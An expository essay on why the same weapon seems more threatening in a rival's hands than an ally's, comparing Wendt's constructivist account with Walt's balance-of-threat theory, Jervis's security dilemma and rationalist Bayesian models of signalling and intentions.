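# Why the Same Weapon or AI Capability Is Perceived Differently Depending on Who Holds It

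## How the same weapon can pose a different threat

Governments and publics find a weapon more threatening when a rival has it than when an ally does. Political scientists have spent decades trying to explain why, mostly by studying nuclear weapons. The same question now comes up about artificial intelligence, which companies as well as states may control.

In *Constructing International Politics*, the political scientist Alexander Wendt (1995) argued that 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than 5 North Korean ones because the British are friends of the United States and the North Koreans are not. Ranking the two arsenals by number of warheads would therefore put them in the wrong order. Wendt gave this much-quoted example in a reply to John Mearsheimer, a neorealist, meaning someone who explains world politics by how material power is spread among states.

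The example involves capability, intention and perceived threat. A capability is what an actor could do with the means it has, whatever it intends. An intention is what the actor aims to do with them. Perceived threat is an observer's judgement of how likely and how harmful the use of that capability would be. The British arsenal could do more harm than the North Korean one, so an American who finds it less threatening must think Britain is less likely to use it, and the number of warheads can't explain that difference in likelihood. If harm were proportional to the number of warheads, the American would have to think British use less than a hundredth as likely. The difference can be smaller than that because five warheads on five cities would already be a catastrophe, and a hundred times as many would do less than a hundred times the harm.

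Observers can also misjudge the threat. Jervis (1978) points out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that decision makers act on how vulnerable they feel, which can differ from how vulnerable they are. British leaders in the 1930s were predisposed to think that Hitler wanted only to put right limited grievances, so they underestimated the threat he posed.

### Anarchy and the security dilemma

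States have to guess at one another's intentions because they live in what international relations scholars call anarchy. Defense Priorities (2024), an American foreign-policy think tank, defines this as the absence of any world government or authority above states. A state that misjudges its neighbour has no higher authority to protect it. Even a correct judgement may later become wrong because, as Jervis observes, minds change, new leaders come to power, and no government can bind its successors. A friendly government's weapons may therefore pass to a hostile one.

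Wendt agrees with Mearsheimer that the international system is anarchic, that states have offensive capabilities and that they can never be fully certain of each other's intentions. But he denies that much follows from these premises. He remarks that he cannot be certain of walking safely to class either, and that "Possibility is not probability". If he is right, a prudent state need not fear every capability that could hurt it regardless of who holds it. Anarchy explains why states must estimate the likelihood of attack, but not what their estimates will be.

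Anarchy also produces the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe. Jervis contrasts this with life inside a country, where people can put bars on their windows without alarming anyone except burglars. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid any other country's coast, cut its trade and isolate its colonies. Other governments could worry about this even if British leaders wanted none of it. In this way, two states that are both content with the status quo can end up arming against each other.

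However, the dilemma does not operate between every pair of states, because a rise in another's capability can lower perceived threat as well as raise it. Jervis argues that a state will welcome an increase in another's power if it expects the other to be its ally. His example is Britain and France after Hitler's rise, when each felt safer as the other added arms.

Jervis's most vivid example is a railway. In 1903 W. G. Nicholson wrote a memorandum for Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence on building a line to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. He reasoned that Britain would gain a "considerable defensive advantage" if it alone built one, while Russia would gain a "considerable offensive advantage" if it alone did. This distinction may be partly sound. Nicholson was concerned with the defence of India, and a Russian line towards India might help an invasion, whereas it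 is harder to see how a British line to Seistan would help Britain invade Russia. The memorandum does not show how much of the difference came from geography and how much from suspicion. Jervis's main criticism is that Nicholson did not consider the possibility that neither side would build.

### Walt's balance-of-threat theory

Stephen Walt developed a theory of how threat differs from power, first in a 1985 article and then in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987). He argues in the book that states ally against the most threatening state, which need not be the strongest. The older balance-of-power idea was that they ally against the strongest. Walt points to the Cold War, when the United States assembled an alliance considerably more capable than the Soviet Union and its allies. If states balanced against power alone, more of them should have joined the weaker Soviet side.

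Four factors determine the level of threat in this theory:

- **Aggregate power:** a state's total resources, such as its population, its economy and its armed strength.
- **Proximity:** how near the state is, since states find it harder to project power over a distance.
- **Offensive capability:** its ability to attack others, as opposed to holding its own ground.
- **Aggressive intentions:** what observers take the state to want. Walt's own phrase is "perceived intentions".

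All four can change when a weapon changes hands, but the first three change for reasons unrelated to the new holder's character. A missile is more dangerous if it belongs to a large neighbour with an army ready to follow up a strike than if it belongs to a small, distant state, even if the two governments are equally peaceful. Sir Edward Grey, the British Foreign Secretary, made a similar argument about the German fleet in a letter to King Edward VII, which Jervis quotes. Grey wrote that if the German navy became the stronger, the German army could conquer Britain, whereas no victory at sea would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin, however strong its navy was. Germany's army made naval superiority worth more to Germany than to Britain. Jervis calls the British position half correct, because the Germans knew that their colonies and trade were vulnerable to the Royal Navy.

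Only the fourth factor concerns what sort of actor the holder is. In Wendt's example, Britain has the larger economy and, by stipulation, the far larger nuclear arsenal, and both countries lie an ocean away from the American mainland. On the facts Wendt gives, the first three factors offer no reason to rank North Korea as the greater threat, so that ranking must rest almost entirely on the fourth.

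Walt starts from perceived intentions and asks which alliances follow from them. His theory doesn't explain how a government comes to see one state's intentions as aggressive and another's as harmless. Shared ideology is one obvious candidate. Walt reports that it is a weaker motive for alliance than threat is, that many alliances that look ideological are really cases of balancing, and that some ideologies set their adherents against each other, as in the split between China and the Soviet Union. But these findings are about the choice of allies, and they don't settle why one state looks hostile to another. Nine years before Walt's book, Jervis had described the question of when one actor sees another as a threat as important and understudied.

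Wendt argues that realists concede the gap when they bring in factors such as ideology, because they then rely on social factors for the crucial part of the explanation while still calling their theory materialist. He cites Walt's "emphasis on ideology" as an example, though Walt's book plays ideology down. The objection still applies to perceived intentions, since nobody can infer intentions from a count of tanks. Constructivists, who hold that shared ideas give weapons their political meaning, would explain the gap through relationships such as friendship and enmity, while rationalists would explain it through inference from evidence, including the holder's identity.

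### What counts as the same weapon

Neither explanation is needed unless the weapons really are the same. If two arsenals differ in a way an observer has good reason to care about, that difference can explain why the observer fears one more than the other. At least four features have to match for the weapons to count as the same.

The weapons must match in destructive power, meaning the number of warheads and the explosive yield of each. They must also match in range, because whether they can reach the observer depends on the missiles or aircraft that carry them and on where the holder bases them. Readiness must match too, since crews can fire a warhead mounted on a ready missile within minutes, while one in a storage bunker takes longer to use. The command arrangements must also match, including who can order a launch, what prevents an accidental launch or one by an officer acting alone,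 and how well the holder guards its weapons against theft.

Wendt specifies how many weapons there are and who holds them, but not their yield, range, state of readiness or system of command. The numbers differ deliberately, which helps his argument because the friend has the larger arsenal. The missing details are more of a problem, because they could either strengthen or weaken his example. If the North Korean warheads could not reach the United States, it would be even more striking that Americans feared them more. If North Korea's command arrangements were looser than Britain's, an American could fear an accident, or the sale of a warhead to a third party, without holding any view on whether North Korea is an enemy. Wendt's second version of the example, in which a British build-up threatens the United States less than a North Korean one would, omits the same details.

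Wendt's example cannot show that friendship produces his ranking, because too many other things differ between the two cases. That doesn't make the ranking wrong; hardly anyone would dispute it, and Wendt expects that neorealists would probably agree with it in practice.

Command arrangements are the hardest of the four features to match, since they belong partly to the weapon and partly to the holder. A state can copy another's locks and launch codes more easily than the discipline of its officer corps or the stability of its government. A weak and distant state with no aggressive aims might still lose control of a warhead, and Walt's list has no obvious place for that worry. As First Lord of the Admiralty, Winston Churchill had a related fear about where warships might end up, whatever their current owners wanted. In a passage that Jervis quotes, Churchill notes that many small states were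 buying or building great ships, and that these might "by purchase, by some diplomatic combination, or by duress" join the line against Britain.

Under Grey's argument about the two navies, an observer who compares two weapons must also consider each holder's circumstances, including its other forces and its distance from the observer. No two real states match in every respect, but researchers can come closer by describing one imaginary weapons programme and changing only the name of the country that owns it, or by following a single arsenal as its owner's relations with other states change.

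### Whose judgement, and of what

Wendt writes of a threat to "the United States" as a whole, but at least three groups within a country judge threats: the leaders who decide policy, the intelligence services that advise them, and the public. These groups have different information. An analyst may have photographs of the launch sites, while a voter may have little more than the name of the country and a general impression of it. The holder's identity may therefore matter more to the voter, but this is a guess until someone measures how much it matters to each group.

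Members of the same group can also disagree about the same weapon held by the same country. When American officials and their advisers argued over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country's margin of safety was large enough to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would make catastrophe nearly certain. Opinion within a group can shift over time. Jervis reports that by the mid-1970s 36 percent of American military officers thought Soviet motives were mainly defensive. Less than twenty years earlier, officers had been divided over whether the Soviet Union wanted to conquer the world or merely to expand. The views of presidents or voters may have changed differently.

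What a study measures also matters, because a government can privately feel threatened, publicly call something a threat, or act on a threat by arming, seeking allies, imposing sanctions or attacking, and it can do any one of these without the others. Dean Rusk, the American Secretary of State during most of the Vietnam War, warned that the structure of peace would crumble if America's pledge to its allies proved worthless. Walt takes statements like this as evidence of what American leaders believed. He may well be right, but a secretary of state defending a war has reason to sound alarmed even if he isn't.

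A state's actions are also an unreliable guide to how threatened it feels. It may build up its forces because its military and arms industry press for them. Or it may hold back because it has urgent needs at home, and so behave, as Jervis puts it, "as though it were relatively invulnerable". Walt's evidence consists largely of alliances, which are actions, so he has to infer the perceived threat behind them.

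British and French policy towards Germany between the wars shows how hard that inference can be. Facing the same Germany, France kept the larger army and moved quickly against German assertiveness, while Britain hoped that conciliation would turn Germany into a supporter of the existing order. Jervis thinks that France saw Germany as more dangerous than Britain did throughout the period, but he adds that in the years just after the First World War France was also willing to give up more of other things for security. France would therefore have been somewhat tougher even if the two governments had agreed on how dangerous Germany was.

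## The constructivist argument that weapons get their meaning from relationships

Wendt's comparison of British and North Korean weapons illustrates a general argument, which he developed in two articles, from 1992 and 1995, and a book from 1999. The numbering here is not his, but the argument has four steps:

1. People and states act towards an object according to what it means to them.
2. Those meanings come from knowledge they share with others.
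3. Friendship and enmity between states consist of shared knowledge of this kind.
4. So weapons and other capabilities explain nothing as such, because they affect politics only through the relationships between states.

In *Anarchy is What States Make of it*, Wendt (1992) borrows from the sociologist Herbert Blumer the idea that people act toward things according to what those things mean to them. He observes that American military power means something different to Canada than to Cuba, although the two countries have similar positions in the distribution of power. This is hard to deny if "meaning" includes anything an observer believes about a weapon, such as how likely its owner is to fire it. But a rationalist can then accept it too, since Canadians may have concluded from the evidence that the United States won't invade. The idea also applies only to how people respond to weapons, because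 a missile would destroy a city even if the inhabitants had never heard of the weapon.

The more distinctive claim is that meanings come from shared knowledge. An American belief that Britain is harmless becomes shared knowledge when the British also believe it and each side knows that the other does. In Wendt's example, professors and students would lose their powers and roles if society forgot what a university is, but a single professor could not bring this about by changing his mind. Enemies have shared knowledge too. During the Cold War, each side expected hostility from the other and knew that the other expected the same.

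However, an observer can judge a threat without sharing any knowledge with the holder. British leaders believed that Hitler's aims were limited, and this made him seem less threatening to them even though he didn't share the belief. Wendt could reply that one-sided beliefs don't last, because the other side's actions eventually contradict them, as Hitler's did. That seems right, but it means that shared knowledge explains long friendships and enmities better than it explains how dangerous a state looks at a particular moment.

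Wendt writes that amity and enmity are "a function of shared understandings", but leaves open where those understandings come from. In *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999), he names four things that can change how states see one another: interdependence, a common fate, becoming more alike, and self-restraint. Some of these depend partly on material conditions. For example, two states that face the same powerful neighbour have a common fate because of their location and the size of the neighbour's army. A materialist could therefore agree that friendship consists of shared ideas and still hold that geography and armies produced them. In the 1995 article, Wendt invites realists to argue this instead of adding social factors to their theory one at a time.

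### Do capabilities explain nothing?

Wendt wrote in 1995 that "material capabilities as such explain nothing." In 1992 he had made the milder claim that the distribution of power may always affect what states decide, but that how it does so depends on their understanding of themselves and each other.

The first three steps support only the milder version. If a weapon's meaning depends on a relationship, counting warheads isn't enough to work out how threatening an arsenal is, but the count may still explain part of it. Suppose North Korea went from 5 warheads to 50 while its relationship with the United States stayed the same. Americans would probably feel more threatened, and only the number of warheads could explain the change. Wendt more or less accepts this. He says in the same article that military build-ups will "of course" concern other states, and that the distribution of capabilities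 matters especially when attackers have the advantage over defenders.

Enmity doesn't explain perceived threat by itself either, because an enemy with no means of attack poses little threat. The same reasoning would therefore imply that enmity explains nothing. Perceived threat depends on both the likelihood of an attack and the harm it would do, so it would be odd to dismiss either one.

The words "as such" allow a more modest reading, in which Wendt means only that capabilities explain nothing on their own. He now seems to prefer this reading. In *When “Old” Constructivism Was New*, Finnemore and Wendt (2024) look back at the theory they helped build in the 1990s. They repeat the example of the 5 and the 500 weapons, but they say that material conditions still matter and that "how they matter depends on what they mean".

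Wendt's position in the 1999 book is less clear. Steve Smith, an international relations scholar who edited the series in which the book appeared, criticizes Wendt in *Wendt's world* (2000) for passages that seem to conflict on whether material forces are a cause independent of ideas. In some, Wendt defends what he calls "rump materialism", the view that material forces have some effects of their own, through the distribution and technical make-up of capabilities, and through geography and natural resources. In others, he writes that material forces have their effects only because they interact with ideas.

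For weapons, much of this conflict disappears if one separates physical effects from political ones. A government's fear of a missile depends on what it believes, normally including beliefs about the missile's range and its warhead's yield, but the range and yield themselves don't depend on anyone's beliefs.

### Ego and alter

If friendship and enmity consist of shared knowledge, then two states that have never met can be neither friends nor enemies. Wendt imagines such a pair and calls them "ego" and "alter", Latin for "I" and "other". Both want to survive and have some material capabilities, but neither has any drive for conquest.

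One side, ego, makes a first gesture toward the other, alter. Ego might advance, retreat, brandish its weapons, lay them down or attack. Alter doesn't know the reason for the gesture, so it infers one from the gesture's physical features, such as the direction of movement, the numbers involved and the immediate consequences, and from what it would itself intend by such a gesture. Alter then responds, and ego has to interpret the response. After one round, each has some tentative expectations about the other. If later rounds confirm these expectations, they become a fairly stable picture of the other side and of oneself in relation to it.

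For example, suppose ego sends troops to guard a river from which both countries draw water. If alter would only move troops to attack, it will probably take this as preparation for an attack and send its own troops. Ego then sees an army approaching and sends more. After a few rounds, each side has good evidence that the other is hostile, though neither was hostile at the start. If alter had sent an envoy instead and ego had withdrawn some troops, the same process could have led them towards trust.

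Wendt gives the example of a visit from an alien civilisation. People would see the visit as threatening if the aliens arrived with a thousand spaceships and destroyed New York, but would feel reassured if they came in one ship and seemed to announce that they came in peace. Before the aliens do anything, Wendt argues, we have no basis for assigning a probability to an attack, and so no reason to assume one is coming.

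The example changes two things at once, since the hostile aliens have more ships and also behave worse. A thousand ships that hovered and did nothing would surely alarm people more than a single ship. The extra alarm couldn't come from knowledge shared with the aliens, because at a first meeting there isn't any. Wendt might say that people would draw on what large fleets have meant in human history. But humans share that knowledge with one another, and they can't learn anything from it about their relationship with the aliens. So capabilities can affect perceived threat before a relationship exists, which is hard to reconcile with the stronger version of his claim.

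Since ego and alter could become friends or enemies, Wendt also needs to explain why states so often distrust each other. He thinks one aggressive state, which he calls a predator, may be enough. If there are only two states and one is a predator, the other must look after itself or suffer. If there are many, the outcome depends on their relationships before the predator appeared. States that already identify with one another will defend the victim, while states that distrust one another will struggle to form an alliance and may fall out once they have beaten the predator. The same aggressor with the same army would therefore do more damage among states that distrust one another than among states that identify with one another.

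E-International Relations' *An Ontological Review of Wendt’s ‘Anarchy Is What States Make of It’* objects that Wendt claims to start before any interaction but presupposes the actors, ego and alter, who interact. Wendt partly concedes this, since he grants each state a government and a wish to survive, and assumes for the sake of argument that domestic society had already created the government. He also sets aside most of domestic politics, though he admits it is important, and Smith finds that his 1999 book gives it no role in forming a state's identity. This omission is serious for explaining perceived threat, because a revolution or an election can replace a friendly government with a hostile one without any interaction between the two states.

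### Causing and constituting

Wendt claims that relationships "constitute" the meaning of weapons. He defines constitution as a logical connection in which one thing could not have the properties it has without the other. For example, nobody would count as a professor without something like a university. Causation is different because a cause and its effect can each exist without the other. A missile test may cause alarm abroad, but some tests alarm nobody, and people are sometimes alarmed when there has been no test.

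An alliance constitutes an allied arsenal in this sense, because without an alliance the weapons would not belong to an ally, but it does not constitute a low level of perceived threat. An American could fear British weapons despite the alliance, for instance because he expected an accident, and could be unworried by the weapons of a country with which the United States had hardly any relationship. Since friendship and low perceived threat can each exist without the other, the link between them is causal, and Wendt needs evidence for it, as for any other causal claim.

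Smith also doubts that constitutive theory is an alternative to causal theory. He reads Wendt as explaining how a thing is constituted mostly to show where its causal powers come from. Smith is also uneasy because he doesn't think a scientific approach suits the social world at all. One can accept his reading of Wendt without sharing that view. Wendt himself says that constitutive theories imply hypotheses that researchers should test.

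Only a constitutive account can answer some questions, such as what makes a weapon count as an ally's. But answering that question does not by itself explain why Americans worry less about British warheads than about North Korean ones.

### Enemies, rivals and friends

In the 1999 book Wendt describes three kinds of relationship between states, which he calls "cultures of anarchy" and names after the philosophers Hobbes, Locke and Kant. States see each other as enemies in a Hobbesian culture, as rivals in a Lockean one, and as friends in a Kantian one.

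Enemies don't accept each other's right to exist, and each expects the other to use as much violence as it can. Five hundred warheads in an enemy's hands could mean the end of one's country. Wendt's 1992 article had described a similar "competitive" system, whose members infer each other's intentions from their capabilities. So by his own account, states in one kind of world judge threats by counting weapons. Neorealists would then be describing that world fairly well, but would be mistaken in thinking that every anarchy is like it.

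Rivals recognise each other's sovereignty and expect to go on existing side by side, though they may still fight over a border. The same five hundred warheads would make a rival harder to resist in a dispute, but its neighbours would not normally expect the rival to wipe them out. Friends settle their disputes without war and help each other against outsiders. A group of states that expects this of its members is a security community. A state may even welcome a friend's warheads, since they might deter a common enemy.

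These cultures describe whole systems, but a state can have different kinds of relationships with different states. Wendt writes that identities are specific to relationships, and that states may compete in some and show solidarity in others. The United States can therefore be a friend to Britain and an enemy to North Korea.

Wendt adds that states can internalise any of the three cultures to three degrees. For example, a state may follow the rule that friends don't attack each other because a stronger state would punish it for breaking the rule. At the second degree, it may follow the rule because it has calculated that peace serves its interests. At the third, it may regard the rule as legitimate, so that it no longer wants to break it or seriously considers doing so.

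Obedience from fear, self-interest, or a sense of legitimacy can look identical from outside, because in every case no state launches its weapons. The difference appears when circumstances change. If the stronger state declines, fear of punishment no longer restrains the others, and if peace stops being beneficial, a state that kept it only out of self-interest may reconsider. Realists can explain obedience from fear, and rationalists can explain obedience from self-interest. Only obedience from a sense of legitimacy requires the constructivist claim that relationships change what states want. The peace between Britain and the United States therefore supports constructivism over its rivals only if it rests on legitimacy, which a long record of peace can't establish by itself.

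States can internalise enmity as well. They may be hostile because they have to be, because they gain from it, or because hostility has become part of who they think they are. Wendt remarked in 1992 that the United States and the former Soviet Union seemed unsure what their interests were once they no longer had each other as enemies. When hostility has become part of how two governments see themselves, they could keep fearing each other's weapons after the original quarrel has ended.

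### The exchange with Mearsheimer

Mearsheimer's "The False Promise of International Institutions", which Wendt was answering in 1995, criticised constructivists along with other "critical theorists". Mearsheimer objected that discourse (the ideas and language through which people understand world politics) does not override power. In his view, states may talk about community, but they still live under anarchy with armed neighbours whose intentions they can't be sure of.

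Wendt accepted these premises. He also accepted that states want to survive and that they are rational, two more premises that Mearsheimer presented as realist. He replied that these premises together make an attack possible but not probable, and that an anarchy of friends differs from an anarchy of enemies. He said it stretched credulity to attribute the peace between Norway and Sweden, the United States and Canada, and Nigeria and Benin to material balancing.

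These pairs are good evidence that capabilities alone don't produce fear. Canada has far weaker forces than it would need to balance the United States, but it doesn't seem worried. The pairs are weaker evidence that shared knowledge keeps the peace, since peace may hold simply because conquering the neighbour wouldn't be worth it.

Wendt's point about probability is also weaker for nuclear weapons than for his own example of walking safely to class. A country within range of 500 warheads risks millions of lives rather than one, so its government may reasonably worry about an attack it considers very unlikely. Dale Copeland, another political scientist, raises the related objection that states can never be certain of others' present or future intentions. These objections do not reverse Wendt's ranking of Britain and North Korea, but they give a government some reason to watch states it does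 not regard as enemies.

Mearsheimer and Wendt also disagreed about Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, who set out to reassure the West in the late 1980s. Both accepted that Soviet nuclear forces gave him a margin of safety. But Wendt argued that the decline in Soviet power can't explain the policy by itself, because another leader might have responded to it more aggressively. Finnemore and Wendt now argue that the West's growing technological lead was a threat only because of the shared hostility of the Cold War. They mention that Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth take a contrasting, materialist view. Wendt seems right that Gorbachev had a choice. But if the nuclear forces made that choice safer, they explain part of what happened, which is another reason to prefer the milder claim about capabilities.

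Wendt qualifies the stronger claim by allowing that changes in material power can affect social relations, as long as those effects turn out to presuppose "still deeper social relations". If a realist produced a case of power changing ideas, Wendt could reply that the change depended on some deeper idea. He does say that the ideas stop at biology and natural resources, but he gives no method for deciding when an explanation has reached that point, so it is hard to know what evidence would count against his claim.

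### What kind of theory it is

Finnemore and Wendt describe constructivism as a social theory rather than a theory of politics. They compare it with rational choice theory, which implies nothing in particular until a researcher specifies who the actors are, what they believe and what they want. Constructivism also needs a researcher to supply such details. It holds that friendship changes what a weapon means, but the researcher must establish which countries are friends.

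Described this way, constructivism competes with realism less directly than the 1995 exchange suggests. Finnemore and Wendt say that placing the two side by side obscures their difference, and they accept that someone could combine them. They also say one could call Jervis the first constructivist in international relations, although as far as they know he never called himself one.

Wendt and Finnemore have both moved on to some extent. Wendt says he "got out of the constructivism business" around 2004. He criticised his own earlier work in 2006 and later wrote a book that tries to ground social science in quantum physics. The article acknowledges that almost nobody else thinks the field should follow him. Finnemore says she was always reluctant to fight over paradigms and just wants to make sense of puzzling politics. Meanwhile, their theory has become conventional. In surveys of international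 relations scholars, the share who said constructivism best described their approach rose from 15 percent in 2004 to 25 percent in 2017, though the survey's expansion beyond the United States may explain part of the rise.

### The charge of circularity

A sceptic could still ask how anyone knows that Britain is a friend of the United States. If the answer is that Americans aren't afraid of British weapons, the friendship can't explain why they aren't afraid.

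Some of Wendt's own statements are open to this charge. He wrote in 1992 that states act differently towards enemies and friends because "enemies are threatening and friends are not", which comes close to a definition. In 1995 he wrote that social structures exist only in practices, and that the Cold War was over once the great powers stopped acting on it. If enmity is only a pattern of hostile acts, it can't also be the reason for them. Wendt makes a similar complaint about realists, accusing them of treating the mere fact of war as proof of realism.

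The story of ego and alter suggests a solution, because it separates earlier acts from later ones. The expectations two states formed in past interactions can explain how they respond to a new gesture. A researcher therefore has to establish what the relationship was before the event it is supposed to explain. She might first look at treaties, joint military planning, or whether people call the other country an ally, and only then at how they react when it acquires a new weapon.

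Wendt came close to a test of this sort in 1992, when he asked whether NATO's members would grow insecure about each other again once the Soviet threat was gone. He answered that they would not if they had reasons independent of that threat for identifying their security with one another. This is a real prediction only if someone finds out in advance whether they had such reasons. An analyst who simply infers a common identity from the alliance's survival learns nothing about the effect of identity.

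Finnemore and Wendt admit that early statements of constructivism often looked vague. They say the hard problems were recognising an identity or an idea in the evidence and knowing that it, rather than something else, produced the outcome.

That last problem remains even when a researcher measures the relationship beforehand. Britain's long record of cooperation with the United States may have made the two countries friends, but it is also evidence that Britain is unlikely to attack. Wendt says that interaction produces the probabilities on which states should act, and few rationalists would disagree. He and the rationalists differ over whether interaction changes only what states believe about each other or also what they want. Americans would worry less about British weapons in either case, so the fact that they do worry less doesn't show which view is right.

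## The rival argument that the holder is evidence of intentions

Rationalists have a simpler explanation of Wendt's example, which is that Americans fear North Korea's weapons more because they think North Korea is more likely to use them. The name of the country is one of their reasons for thinking so. Others might include its government's past actions, its stated aims, and its disputes with the United States. On this account, a holder's identity matters as evidence of intentions that observers can't see directly, and someone who already knew those intentions wouldn't need it.

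In *Rational Theory of International Politics*, Charles Glaser says that a state's strategy depends on its motives, the material factors that determine its military capabilities, and its information, above all about its adversary's motives. The holder's identity would be part of that information. According to a George Washington University (2012) feature, the theory divides adversaries into those that want only security and those that are greedy and want to revise the status quo. A state that wants only security can still look greedy to a neighbour that knows little about it.

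### Probability times harm

Perceived threat can be written as a product:

T = p × H

Here p is the observer's estimate of the probability that the holder will use its weapons in a given period, say a year, and H is the harm the observer expects if it does. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates for any real country.

If harm is proportional to the number of warheads, Wendt's two arsenals are equally threatening to an observer who thinks North Korea is 100 times more likely than Britain to use its weapons. For example, the observer might put the yearly chance at 1 in 100 for North Korea and 1 in 10,000 for Britain.

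The break-even ratio is always the harm from 500 warheads divided by the harm from 5. If harm rose with the square root of the number of warheads, the ratio would be 10. If 5 warheads would do half as much harm as 500, it would be only 2. Someone could then rank the arsenals as Wendt does without holding an extreme belief about North Korea.

The formula also covers Wendt's second version, in which a British build-up worries the United States less than a North Korean one. If p stays the same, a build-up adds p times the extra harm, so the same warheads add less threat when p is small. But a build-up can change p. A government with 50 warheads might risk a war it would have avoided with 5. Or it might become less likely to fire first, because it no longer fears losing its whole arsenal in a surprise attack.

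### One missile test and two holders

The observer's estimate of p depends on what kind of state she thinks the holder is. Suppose there are only two kinds, hostile and benign, and that in any year a hostile state has a 1 percent chance of using its weapons and a benign one a 0.01 percent chance, mainly through accident. If she thinks one state has a 0.5 probability of being hostile and another a 0.01 probability, she should think the first is about 25 times likelier to use its weapons. If the first has 5 warheads and the second 500, she should still expect more harm from the second if harm is proportional to the number of warheads, but more from the first under the square-root assumption. Trust cannot lower her estimate below 0.01 percent a year, the chance for a state she is certain is benign.

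Now suppose that each state tests a missile. A hostile state would carry out such a test with probability 0.8 and a benign one with probability 0.2. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new probability that the state is hostile, where q is the probability before the test:

0.8q ÷ (0.8q + 0.2(1 − q))

For the suspected state, q is 0.5 and the result is 0.8. For the trusted state, q is 0.01 and the result is about 0.04. The gap between them grows from 0.49 to 0.76, even though the observer applies the same rule to the same event. So a stronger reaction to a rival's missile test than to an ally's doesn't by itself show bias.

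However, whether the gap has grown depends on how it is measured. Before the test, the observer thought the suspected state was 50 times as likely to be hostile as the trusted one, and afterwards only about 21 times as likely. A researcher who records answers in percentage points would find that the test widened the gap, while one who compares ratios would find that it narrowed.

Further tests eventually close the gap on either measure:

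| Tests seen | Suspected state hostile | Trusted state hostile | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| 4 | over 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

By the fourth test, the observer thinks that even her old ally is probably hostile. Her view changes this fast only because the table treats each test as independent evidence. In practice, she would learn little from a second test in the same programme that she hadn't learned from the first, so the gap could stay wide for a long time.

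### Why announcements don't settle it

A holder can't reassure others just by announcing that it is benign, because a hostile state would make the same announcement. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) uses this problem to help explain why wars happen. Because both sides lose lives and resources in a war, under very broad conditions both would prefer some settlement to fighting. They can fail to reach one because each knows things about its own capabilities and resolve that the other doesn't, and has a reason to misrepresent them, or because neither can commit itself to keeping the bargain.

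In Bayesian terms, an observer learns something from an act only if one kind of state is more likely to do it than the other. A credible signal must therefore be costly to a dishonest sender, though it need not cost an honest one anything (Yoder, 2026, *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*). Governments usually meet this condition in one of two ways. They can tie their hands, for instance by making a public pledge that would be embarrassing to break, or they can sink costs by paying for something up front, such as fortifications to protect disputed land.

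Yoder argues that both work better for showing that one will fight than for showing that one is harmless. A leader who backs down from a public threat looks weak, but a leader who means the threat doesn't run that risk. Promises of restraint are less credible, because a hawkish public may not mind if its leader breaks one. Yoder cites experiments in which the public punished leaders less for breaking an assurance than for abandoning a threat, or didn't punish them at all. Many reassuring acts also harm even honest states. A country that cuts its army to calm one neighbour is more exposed to all the others.

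This can make peaceful states look hostile. Suppose a state is equally likely to be benign or hostile, and that half of benign states would cut their forces but only 5 percent of hostile ones would. If the state makes a cut, the probability that it is hostile falls from 0.5 to about 0.09. If it makes no cut, the probability rises to about 0.66, even though half of all benign states would have done the same.

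The intentions of rising powers are even harder to judge. A hostile state has good reason to cooperate while it is weak, since early aggression might provoke others into stopping its rise. If 90 percent of benign rising states and 80 percent of hostile ones cooperate, seeing a state cooperate lowers the probability that it is hostile only from 0.5 to 0.47. Yoder thinks this is why American observers found China so difficult to judge in the early 2000s. China had not yet tried to overturn much, but some observers pointed out that even a hostile China would have behaved that way. In the late nineteenth century, British leaders had similar difficulty judging the United States, which was growing stronger behind high tariffs. They could not easily tell whether the Americans objected to an open trading order or were happy to let Britain pay for it.

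*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) describes two opposed views of how far a benign state can convince others that it is benign. Offensive realists think that states have to assume the worst about each other. Others think that a rational benign state should always be able to find a gesture that sacrifices enough to be believed without being too risky to make. The paper adds that there was little empirical work on the question.

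The rationalist explanation of Wendt's ranking works only if the second answer is at least partly right. If Americans had to assume the worst about every state, they would assume it about Britain too, and would then fear its larger arsenal more. Yoder's position is compatible with the explanation, since he thinks reassurance is harder than threatening but not impossible.

### Copeland's objection and the constructivist reply

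In *The Constructivist Challenge to Structural Realism*, Copeland (2000, reprinted in Guzzini and Leander 2005) defends structural realism, also called neorealism, and accuses Wendt of neglecting uncertainty. Wendt had claimed that realists can explain conflict only by tacitly assuming that some states are aggressive. Copeland answers that uncertainty about each other's motives can be enough to make two security-seeking states fight. He adds that states have incentives to deceive each other, which Wendt doesn't discuss, so when a state cooperates, its neighbours have to ask whether it is peaceful or only pretending.

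Copeland also argues that a state may turn aggressive for domestic reasons that no foreign diplomacy can control, a problem Wendt leaves open by setting domestic politics aside. Prudent leaders will therefore ask what a neighbour could do if it changed, however friendly it is now, and will worry about any decline in their own power. Suppose a friendly government has a 0.5 percent chance each year of giving way to a hostile one. The chance of this happening at least once in thirty years is about 14 percent. A government deciding how to respond to a neighbour's new weapons may have to think that far ahead.

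Uncertainty about future intentions is a good reason to keep watching British warheads, but it can't explain why Americans fear North Korean ones more. An observer who knew only that any government might change would fear Britain's arsenal more, because it is larger. To explain Wendt's ranking by future intentions, a rationalist also needs evidence that a hostile government is less likely to come to power in Britain than to remain in power in North Korea. That evidence isn't hard to find, but it is about the two holders and doesn't follow from uncertainty in general. Copeland's objection is therefore stronger against the claim that capabilities explain nothing than against the claim that relationships matter.

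Constructivists can reply that uncertainty doesn't determine how afraid a state should be. In his 1999 book, Wendt considers states that would all rather get along but assume the worst because they are uncertain and averse to risk. He agrees that such states could end up fighting as enemies do, but he thinks a shared picture of their situation ultimately drives them. A government in this world can justify an attack by saying that everyone knows the victim would have attacked first. Other governments accept this justification only because they share that picture.

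A constructivist can likewise say that the probabilities before the missile test are social, because the figure of 0.01 reflects decades of treaties, visits and talk of alliance. The meaning of the test is social too. If an ally tests its missile at the observer's own range, by arrangement, an ally with hostile intentions might be no more likely to do so than a benign one. The figures of 0.8 and 0.2 would then no longer apply, and the observer should learn nothing about the ally's intentions from the test.

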